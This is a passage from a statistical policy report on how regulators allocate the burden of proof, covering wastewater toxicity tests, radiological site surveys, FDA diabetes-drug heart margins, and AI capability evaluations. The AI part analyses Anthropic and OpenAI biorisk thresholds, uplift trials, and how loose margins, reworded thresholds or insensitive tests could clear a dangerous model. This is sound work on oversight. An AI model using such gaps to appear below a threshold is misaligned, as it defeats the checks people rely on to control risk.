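The EPA replied that dischargers can reduce these failures by using more replicates than the required minimum. In the example, using 20 water fleas per group instead of ten would cut the failure rate for an effluent with no effect from 11% to under 2%. For an effluent with a 10% effect, the rate would fall from 34% to 17%, and reaching 5% would take 40 per group. A discharger whose data are twice as variable needs about four times as many animals to get the same failure rate.

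Dischargers have to make this decision before the test begins. The agency does not let them add replicates to a finished test, so they cannot keep collecting data until the effluent passes. Dischargers can also pay for better laboratory work, which reduces the variation between animals.

The EPA called this a "clear incentive" to improve precision. But its 2010 documents came out before states had much experience with the procedure, so they could show that extra replicates would help dischargers but not that dischargers would pay for them. In California, the best-documented response from dischargers has been litigation.

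### California requires the test

California's State Water Resources Control Board began work on new toxicity rules in 2003 and put the Test of Significant Toxicity into its plans in 2011. It adopted the rules in December 2020 and readopted them in October 2021. The rules apply to the state's rivers, lakes, enclosed bays and estuaries, and require dischargers to analyse their toxicity data with the test.

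The Camarillo Sanitary District and two associations of wastewater agencies sued. A trial court rejected their claims, but the California Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision on 5 August 2025. In *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2025), the court ruled that the state cannot use the test to decide whether dischargers comply with federal permits.

The ruling depends on how federal law defines toxicity. A laboratory can measure the concentration of copper in several ways and be right or wrong about it. Toxicity has no such independent value, because the regulations define it by the procedure that measures it. Lawyers and chemists call it a "method-defined analyte". For chronic freshwater tests, federal regulations approve two results, or endpoints:

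- The "no observed effect concentration" (NOEC) is the highest concentration at which the organisms do not do significantly worse than the controls.
- The "25% inhibition concentration" (IC25) is the estimated concentration that reduces growth or reproduction by 25%.

The Test of Significant Toxicity yields neither of these. The judges concluded that it replaces the approved definition of toxicity with a new one, which the EPA has never adopted as a formal rule.

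The State Board argued that the federal regulations govern how laboratories generate toxicity data and leave the statistical analysis open. It cited the EPA's manual, which acknowledges that other statistical methods are defensible. The court read that flexibility as covering only how to calculate the two approved endpoints. It reasoned that otherwise the state could set the limit at a 99% reduction in growth and call water toxic only if almost all growth stopped.

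The judges used the minnow results to show that the definition had changed. For the same effluents, 98% of tests counted as toxic under the old method and 0% under the new one.

The court thought the EPA was probably right that the new test identifies toxicity more effectively and is fairer to dischargers at risk of false positives. It also upheld the State Board's rules under state law, so it objected only to their use for federal permits.

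The main difficulty was the margin that a reversed null needs, more than the reversal itself. Without a margin, an effluent would have to do significantly better than clean water to pass, and at the 5% level a harmless effluent would fail 95% of the time. The old test had no stated margin, so any regulator who reversed it also had to decide how much harm counts as toxic. The court held that federal regulations had already settled that question.

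"No observed effect" is not a fixed level of harm, though the judges treated it as a different level from a 25% reduction. In the water flea example, a 15% effect counts as toxic under the old method if the animals vary by 3 offspring and non-toxic if they vary by 6. The approved endpoint therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as on the effluent.

States may set stricter standards than federal law requires, but the State Board did not defend its rules on that ground. That defense would have been hard to make because many effluents with small effects pass the new test but would fail the old one.

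### Where the case stands

Another panel of the Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion in an unpublished opinion in December 2024. On 12 November 2025, the state Supreme Court agreed to review the Camarillo ruling, according to GMSR's *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025), a case note from an appellate law firm. The justices will consider only whether California's adoption of the test violates federal regulations and whether courts should defer to the EPA's and the State Board's readings of those regulations. The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending on 24 July 2026.

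The lawsuit suggests that tested parties may fight a reversed null even when it can work in their favour. A discharger with precise data and small effects is less likely to fail under the new test than under the old one, but a discharger with noisy data has to pay for extra replicates or accept more failures. The plaintiffs include associations that represent many agencies.

### Radioactive sites and the choice between two nulls

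American regulators have described both presumptions for contaminated land and explained when to use each. The EPA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy and Defense jointly publish the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual* (MARSSIM). Site owners use it to plan the final survey that determines whether they can release land or buildings from radiological control.

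Under Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the remaining radioactivity exceeds the release limit, so the site is presumed dangerous. Under Scenario B, the null is that the site meets the limit, so it is presumed safe. Revision 1 of the manual, published in 2000, is built around Scenario A. A companion report from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out Scenario B in 1998, and the agencies included both scenarios in the draft Revision 2 they issued for public comment in 2021.

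Suppose surveyors take 15 measurements and count how many are below the limit. If a site's median level is exactly at the limit, each measurement is equally likely to be above or below it, and the chance that at least 12 are below is 1.8%. Under Scenario A at the 5% level, the site needs at least 12 measurements below the limit to be released. Under Scenario B, with the same limit, it stays closed only if at least 12 are above. If 4 to 11 measurements are below the limit, the owner may release the site under Scenario B but not under Scenario A.

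### The gray region

Survey planners define a "gray region", a range of true contamination levels where they accept a higher chance of error because a mistake there would matter less or would cost too much to avoid.

Under Scenario A, the gray region lies just below the limit. A site in this range is acceptable but may fail. The planners control false clearances at the region's upper edge, which is the limit, and false alarms at its lower edge. The manual suggests starting with the lower edge at half the limit and then adjusting it.

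The width of the gray region largely determines the cost of the survey. Take a limit of 100 units, measurements with a standard deviation of 25, and a 5% limit on both errors. The manual's method, which includes a 20% allowance for lost or unusable samples, gives these numbers:

| Lower edge of the gray region | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| 50 units | 15 |
| 75 units | 29 |
| 87.5 units | 89 |

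An owner whose site is at 87.5 units can either pay for 89 measurements or remove more soil and take fewer. Wastewater dischargers can similarly use more replicates or treat the water further. Reversing the null can therefore lead tested parties to make their site or wastewater safer, as well as to measure it better.

In its guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a 5% false clearance rate and lets the site owner choose the false alarm rate. The owner pays for false alarms through extra surveys and unnecessary cleaning, so the Commission has little reason to set that rate itself. For wastewater, the EPA instead fixed the false alarm rate and let the false clearance rate vary.

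### When Scenario B is needed

Scenario A does not work when a site must have no radioactivity above the natural background. Its gray region would have to lie below zero added radioactivity, and no site can be cleaner than that. As with any claim of exactly zero effect, no number of measurements could prove that a site has no added radioactivity.

Planners then use Scenario B. The gray region begins at the limit and extends up to the discrimination limit, a level that the survey must be able to detect reliably. Sites in this range exceed the limit but may pass.

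Like any presumption of safety, Scenario B rewards poor surveys. With only four measurements, even four high readings would not be significant at the 5% level (the chance is 1 in 16), so every site would pass. With more measurements, a site whose true level is one standard deviation above the limit would pass this often:

| Measurements | Chance that the contaminated site passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
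| 5 | 58% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 15 | 20% |

As a safeguard, planners must show in advance that the survey has enough power, meaning that it would probably detect contamination at the discrimination limit. After the survey, they recalculate the power using the variation they actually found. If the measurements were noisier than expected and power was too low, failing to reject the null is not enough to release the site.

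This check differs from the after-the-fact power calculation that Hoenig and Heisey criticised, which uses the observed effect. The planners fix the effect in advance and update only their estimate of the noise. The check achieves much of what a reversed null would have, because an owner with too few measurements cannot pass by default. Surveyors using Scenario B also run a second test for small contaminated patches, which an average over the whole site could hide.

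### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and reported 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%. The FDA had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Trials designed to test blood sugar control were usually short and recorded few heart attacks, so they provided little evidence about heart risk.

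In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance that reversed the presumption for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Companies had to compare the rate of major heart events, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, in patients on the new drug and in a control group. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but companies treated it as a requirement. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

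| Upper end of the interval before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The data do not support approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval is possible, but the company must then show that the ratio is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further heart trial |

A drug whose true risk ratio equals either margin has a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that margin. For a drug with no effect on heart risk, power depends on the number of heart events, and adding patients raises power only by adding events. To have 90% power, a trial with equal groups needs 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln R)² events, where R is the margin. That is 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3.

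The wider first margin let useful drugs reach patients sooner, at some risk to those patients. With 122 events, the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.8 whenever the estimated ratio is below about 1.26. A drug that really raises heart risk by 30% would pass the first test about 44% of the time. It would then have only a 2.5% chance of passing the second test, but patients would be taking it while the company ran the trial.

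### What the heart trials found

Companies responded with trials far larger than was usual in diabetes research. They often recruited patients who already had heart disease, because these patients have events more often. If 1% of patients have an event each year, collecting 611 events in three years requires about 20,000 patients, but at 4% it requires about 5,000. The FDA had asked for high-risk patients, but relying on them makes the results less certain for healthier people.

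The table shows five of the large trials, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2013 and 2016:

| Drug | Patients | Risk ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 0.96 | Upper bound 1.16 |
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 1.02 | 0.89 to 1.17 |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

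All five ruled out a 30% increase. Empagliflozin and liraglutide also reduced heart events, and patients on empagliflozin had 38% fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease than those on placebo. Companies might never have run trials large enough to find these benefits if the FDA had not required them to test for harm.

The saxagliptin trial also found that patients on the drug were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure. The drug passed the main test with an estimated ratio of 1.00, but a margin limits only the outcome it applies to, and the main measure did not include these hospitalizations.

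ITCA 650, an implanted pump that delivers the diabetes drug exenatide, had a less reassuring result. Its estimated risk ratio was 1.21, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.63. An ordinary test would find no significant increase. Under the FDA's scheme, the product met the first margin but not the second, so its heart risk remained unresolved. The FDA did not approve it, and in 2023 the agency's advisers voted unanimously that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, which also included kidney injury.

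### Why the FDA changed course

By 2018 many trials had ruled out a 30% increase, and the FDA asked its advisers whether to keep the requirement. They voted 10 to 9 in favor. But in March 2020 the agency proposed new guidance without the two margins, noting that the completed trials had not found an increased risk of the heart events that had prompted the policy.

The evidence against rosiglitazone had also weakened. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after independent experts re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks compared with other diabetes drugs.

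A run of clean results is a good reason to relax a presumption of danger, but there are two possible explanations for those results. New diabetes drugs may seldom harm the heart, in which case the trials were an expensive way to confirm it. Or companies may have dropped risky drugs early because they expected them to fail the trials. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the published trials, because they include only drugs that companies thought worth testing.

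Under the 2020 proposal, a company should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including exposure in older patients and people with heart or kidney disease. Suppose the company also has 4,000 patient-years in a comparison group, and 1% of patients in each group have a heart event each year. That gives 80 events. If the drug has no effect on heart risk, the upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio would typically be about 1.55, so the company could usually rule out a ratio of 1.8 but not 1.3.

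## How AI capability tests allocate the burden

AI developers have written a presumption of danger into their policies, mostly without stating error rates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties stronger safeguards to "capability thresholds" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a rule that requires the safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and also if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The null hypothesis is therefore that the model is at or near the threshold, and unclear evidence leads to stronger safeguards. The phrase "sufficiently far below" serves as a margin but doesn't give it a numerical value.

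### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include classifiers that block information about biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the threshold for these safeguards if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it "could not rule out" that they were needed, although it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

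The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4. After launching its previous model, it had already decided to protect its next frontier model even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary, partly to gain practice with them. It also said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This fits a presumption of danger, because failing to show that a model is below the threshold does not prove it dangerous, and better data can still show that it is below.

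Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models and their tests, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. "Rule-out" evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, which corresponds to proof of safety, and "rule-in" evaluations that it has crossed one, which corresponds to proof of hazard. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations.

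Some tests had numerical thresholds. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling a model out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released without ASL-3 safeguards, scored 55% and 63.5%.

Both of Sonnet 4's scores fall between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but a presumption of danger required it to be below the rule-out threshold. The case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore depended on other evidence, including a small uplift trial and conversations in which biosecurity specialists from Deloitte tried to get dangerous help from the model.

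In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether such evaluations are good evidence about amateur bioweapons development. Anthropic based its conclusion on several kinds of evidence rather than a single statistical test, and gave no overall rate of false clearances or false alarms.

### An uplift trial with a margin of 2.8

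The uplift trial came closest to a formal test. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

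Both ratios are below 2.8, so a rule based only on the estimates would have cleared both models, but Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out. A non-inferiority test formalizes that judgement. Its null hypothesis is that the average score with the model is at least 2.8 times the average without it. The test statistic is 2.8 times the control group's average score minus the model group's average score, divided by the standard error of that difference.

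The standard error depends on what "±" stands for, which Anthropic did not define alongside the scores. Assuming nine people per group, a fresh calculation gives these one-sided p-values:

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.43 | 0.24 |

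Opus 4 fails however "±" is read, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision. Sonnet 4 passes at the 5% level only if "±" is the standard deviation. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released one, which makes a low result more likely. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the outcome to change.

A more basic flaw is that no score could reach the fivefold limit. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, so even a perfect plan would score only four times the control average. The commentary quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic staff, conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic gave an alternative limit of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the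 largest possible gain over 25% is 75 points.

A score of 70% would reach the 2.8 limit, which was the one that mattered for clearing a model. Anthropic acknowledged that planning on paper is a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and hands-on skill. It said it had adopted a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

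OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but would treat the model as High as a precaution.

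OpenAI thus did not treat a lack of proof that the model was hazardous as proof that it was safe. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together move a model past it. Repeated non-inferiority tests can miss this kind of drift between versions.

The biological evidence was mixed. The model scored below the median expert on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols. It beat 80% of experts with doctorates, but not their consensus answers, on questions about knowledge that scientists usually pick up through practice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten hard questions that required extensive literature searches, and it answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven outside experts used the model for three to five hours each. They saw substantial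 potential for uplift, particularly for people with laboratory experience, but thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement.

None of the biology evaluations OpenAI listed was a randomised comparison of people with and without the model. OpenAI reported confidence intervals for some scores but set no margin for uplift and no limit on the chance of a wrong classification. The High rating was an expert judgement based on a body of evidence.

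Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the decision in the same terms in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same reason, according to the model family's system card, *GPT-5*.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was below the High level. The model performed about as well as o3. In a simulated attack on an online retailer's network, it never reached the goal unaided in 30 runs. If the runs were independent, zero successes in 30 rules out success rates above 9.5% at the 5% level. An attacker with a 9.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. The model also rarely got past the early stages, which gave OpenAI further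 reason to doubt that it was so capable. But OpenAI did not state how low a success rate the evaluation had to rule out, so the strength of the "below High" finding is unclear.

### What "threshold not crossed" can mean

Developers more often report that a model has not crossed a threshold. If the test presumes danger, this means the evidence was strong enough to place the model below the threshold, but if it presumes safety, it may mean only that nobody found convincing evidence that the model was above it. A reader needs the margin, the error rates and the rule for unclear results to tell which claim the developer is making.

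Anthropic made the stronger claim that it could "confidently rule out" Opus 4 having the capability for the next threshold up, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. The evidence included two days of conversations with one bioengineering and biosecurity expert, who thought the model was unlikely to help other experts to a seriously concerning degree. Every model tested was clearly below the rule-out limit on four of six computational biology tasks. Many of the outputs on the other two tasks were above the limit, which Anthropic attributed partly to answers that models could look up or remember.

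Anthropic also compared Opus 4 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on questions about engineering harmless organisms. The average scores were 0.45 ± 0.08 for Opus 4 and 0.41 ± 0.10 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic fairly called the similarity "weak evidence" against a large increase in capability. If the ranges are 95% intervals, the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.15, more than a third of Sonnet 3.7's score. The evaluation had no clear threshold, so nobody could say whether an increase of that size mattered.

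The table summarises how these decisions allocated the burden. "None stated" refers only to the overall decision, since some individual scores had intervals.

| Decision | Presumption | Margin or limit | Error rates | Result of unclear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, ASL-3 | Danger | 2.8 times in the uplift trial, 50% on virology tasks | None stated | Stronger safeguards |
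| Claude Opus 4, ASL-4 | Danger | Limits on some tasks, expert judgement on others | None stated | Stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Danger, as a precaution | No number for uplift | None stated | Stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, cyberattacks | Not stated | No success rate to rule out | None stated | Not stated |

Later findings have depended more openly on overall judgement. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of the scaling policy adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. It also reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

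The next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do more damage than any past attack. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. A companion summary, *CB Threat Models*, explains that the model designed needlessly complicated experiments, was bad at prioritizing feasible plans, and could not distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. These are observed weaknesses, so they are better evidence than a lack of alarming results. But experts have to judge whether they put the model far enough below the threshold, because a p-value can't establish that.

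The wording of a threshold can matter as much as a numerical margin. CB-2 originally described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, Anthropic later redefined it as the ability to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model could give such a team substantial help without replacing a world-leading specialist. The new wording therefore makes it easier for a developer to show that a model is below the threshold. Drug regulators guard against this problem by requiring companies to fix the margin before they see the results.

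### Models judged as safe as an earlier one

Developers can also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. Anthropic did this in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It had judged that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties, so Anthropic judged its risk to be very low too. This argument has the form of a non-inferiority claim with Fable 5 as the comparator, but it combines judgements about several properties.

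Under the European Union's Code of Practice, this kind of argument can exempt a company from independent assessment, because the Code makes an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. The Future of Life Institute's paraphrase implies that the company must already have proved the similarity. If so, the default assumption is that the new model may be more dangerous, and the assessment goes ahead when the comparison is unclear.

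The words "similarly safe" imply a margin, since "safer" would not allow any increase in risk. The size of that margin can decide the outcome. In the earlier example of two models with 1,000 attempts each, the data ruled out an increase of more than 4.2 points. The new model qualifies if "similarly safe" allows an increase of just under 5 points, but the company needs more data if it allows only 3.

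A company could avoid choosing a margin by requiring only that the new model score no higher than the old one, but this rule controls neither error rate. With 100 attempts per model, a new model with a true success rate of 20% would pass about 20% of the time against an old model with a true rate of 15%. A new model identical to the old one would fail about 46% of the time. A company with a more dangerous model would also have a reason to keep the test small, which a reversed null should prevent.

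A statistical version of the exception would need a margin for each relevant capability, an upper confidence bound on any increase, and a comparator whose risk is still acceptable. It would also need to account for differences that a shared test might miss, such as access to more tools.

### Reanalysing a randomised biology trial

Few uplift studies are large enough to put a useful bound on risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having run a human uplift trial as of July 2025. Other lists include earlier studies by OpenAI and Meta, but most of those studies tested planning or answering questions.

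*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used safe stand-in materials, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

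The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The test for an increase gave a p-value of 0.759.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase in the success rate, so its null hypothesis was that AI did not help. They allowed a 5% false alarm rate and planned for 90% power if the success rate rose from 18.8% to 40.4%. They reported no significant difference and acknowledged that low success rates had left the trial underpowered. Using the success rate in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. They did not set a margin for showing that any uplift was small.

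Readers can still reverse the null using the published counts. The paper does not report the bounds and p-values below, which were calculated for this report using a score method. This method is more reliable than a simple normal approximation when successes are rare. The one-sided 95% upper bounds are an increase of 5.4 percentage points and a success rate 2.2 times as high with AI as without it. The simple approximation gives 4.9 points and 2.3 times.

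| Increase to rule out | One-sided p-value | Ruled out at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.06 | No |
| 10 points | 0.006 | Yes |
| 2 times | 0.07 | No |
| 2.15 times (the ratio assumed in planning) | 0.054 | No |
| 2.8 times (Anthropic's limit) | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 times | 0.01 | Yes |
| 5 times | Below 0.001 | Yes |

An exact calculation, which suits small counts but tends to be conservative, gives an upper bound of 3.0 on the odds ratio. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that corresponds to a success rate about 2.7 times as high. Both methods therefore rule out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

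What the results rule out depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The results easily rule out the 21.6-point rise that Hong and colleagues had planned for, but they narrowly fail to rule out the corresponding ratio of 2.15, because both groups succeeded much less often than expected. The conclusion about tripling also depends on only nine successes. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the score method would no longer have ruled out a tripling.

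After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the results of all the tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and its starting assumptions.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

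The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match that of the researchers' ordinary 95% confidence interval for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62. The lower limits differ greatly because the Bayesian model uses tasks where more people succeeded. The model also turns a slightly unfavourable raw ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of modest uplift. The Bayesian analysis is more informative about AI's average effect if the tasks are similar enough to combine, while the reanalysis uses only the outcome the researchers chose in advance.

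One of the separate tasks, cell culture, gives more reason for caution. 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). By the same kind of calculation as before, the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 26 percentage points. Among participants who attended at least 90% of the sessions or finished every task early, the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Someone concerned about help with individual steps could not conclude from this trial that AI was harmless.

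The results apply to the models available between June and August 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with two newer models added near the end. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The upper bound of 2.2 applies to novices using those models under those conditions, so it does not rule out a larger gain from a model released in 2026.

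### Is a fivefold margin defensible?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that uplift studies have at least 95% power at a 5% significance level to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They reason that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. If a study finds no significant uplift, they want researchers to run an equivalence test such as TOST before claiming safety.

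In a review of nine public evaluations, six ended with only non-significant results, and four of those six published no data on the size of the effect. OpenAI, for example, found a non-significant uplift of 1.15 times in a study with 25 people per group.

The proposal would correct much of the imbalance between the two presumptions. It sets both error rates at 5%, as in the earlier 133-task design, so it matters little which hypothesis is the null. It also requires TOST, which prevents researchers from treating an inconclusive study as proof of safety. A non-inferiority test would be better, though, because only an increase in harm matters here. Researchers should also run the test when uplift is statistically significant, since a real effect can still be smaller than the margin.

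The proposal is less convincing on the size of the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, with uplift measured as performance with AI divided by performance without it. What that allows depends on how often people succeed without AI:

| Success without AI | Success at five times that rate | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
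|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 1% | 5% | 40 |
| 10% | 50% | 400 |
| 20% | 100% | 800 |
| 25% | Impossible | Not applicable |

At a baseline of 10%, a model that raised success to 40% would be below the margin, although it would produce 300 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. Passing the test would also require only a small study, since about 23 people per group would meet the proposed power requirement at that baseline. Above a baseline of 20%, no model could reach the margin.

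Very low baselines cause a different problem. If people cannot do a task without AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a control group can also have no successes by chance. Suppose 2% of people succeed with or without AI, and the groups are the size of those in the Hong trial. In 17% of trials, the control group would have no successes and the AI group would have at least one, so a model that doesn't help would seem to create a new capability.

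The best argument for a wide margin is that tests may exaggerate real uplift. Someone who writes a better plan still has to obtain materials and carry it out, so a fivefold gain in a test could be a much smaller gain in practice. But tests could also understate real uplift if they don't provide the tools or time that a determined attacker would have. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

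A more defensible margin would be based on how much extra harm society would accept. If N people attempt something harmful and a share p would succeed without AI, uplift of U times adds N × p × (U − 1) successes. Suppose 100 people make an attempt and 1% would succeed without AI, so we would expect one success. Fivefold uplift would add four more. If society would accept at most half an extra success, the margin is an uplift of 1.5 times.

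These inputs are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones well for biological attacks. But they show that a developer who uses a fivefold margin to clear a model is assuming either that successes are so rare that multiplying them by almost five is tolerable, or that real uplift is far below what the test measures. The developer should have to defend one of those assumptions. Five times is easier to justify as a rule-in limit. Anthropic used it that way, with a much lower limit for ruling a model out. With a margin of 1.5, the Hong trial would not clear even the mid-2025 models it tested.

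## Why a finding of no capability needs proof that the test could find one

The confidence bounds in the earlier sections, including those from the Hong trial, account only for random error, not for a test that consistently makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. If the test is biased in this way, more data narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Evaluators who use a reversed null can then clear a dangerous model with high confidence.

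### How faults make two drugs look alike

Suppose an old drug cures 80% of the patients who take it and a new drug cures 70%. The margin is 10 percentage points, so the new drug should fail a non-inferiority test. But 20% of patients in each group never take their tablets, and half of those patients recover anyway. The cure rates in the trial become 74% and 66%, so the difference shrinks to 8 points.

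The missed tablets make it harder to show that the old drug is better, but they help a company that wants to show that the new one is non-inferior. At the 2.5% level, the new drug would pass about 10% of trials with 500 patients per group, 28% with 2,000 and 87% with 10,000. Without the missed tablets, it would pass 2.5% of trials at every size.

Drug regulators say a trial that can detect such differences has assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, defines this as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Europe's regulator still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

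A trial that finds one drug better than another has shown that it could detect a difference. A successful non-inferiority trial gives no such proof, because two drugs also look alike when neither works. Even effective drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. If a trial without a placebo group finds a new drug for one of these conditions non-inferior to an existing one, the result therefore reveals little about whether the new drug works.

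The FDA lists other faults besides missed tablets. Researchers may enrol patients who do not have the disease or who would have recovered anyway. Assessors who know that everyone is taking an active drug may record improvement too readily. The European Medicines Agency adds that doctors may give extra medicine to patients who are doing badly. If more of those patients are on the weaker drug, the extra medicine hides that drug's weakness.

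Trialists without a placebo group have to argue for assay sensitivity indirectly, by showing that similar past trials reliably separated good drugs from poor ones and that the way the new trial was run did not undermine this ability. An unusually high or low cure rate on the old drug is a warning sign. A three-group trial of the new drug, the old drug and a placebo gives direct evidence, because researchers can check whether the old drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did before.

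The FDA also says that researchers have less reason to avoid faults that would hide a difference when they hope to rule one out than when they hope to find one. Reversing the null gives them a reason to reduce noise, but not to make the test sensitive to harm.

### Everyone assigned and those who followed the protocol

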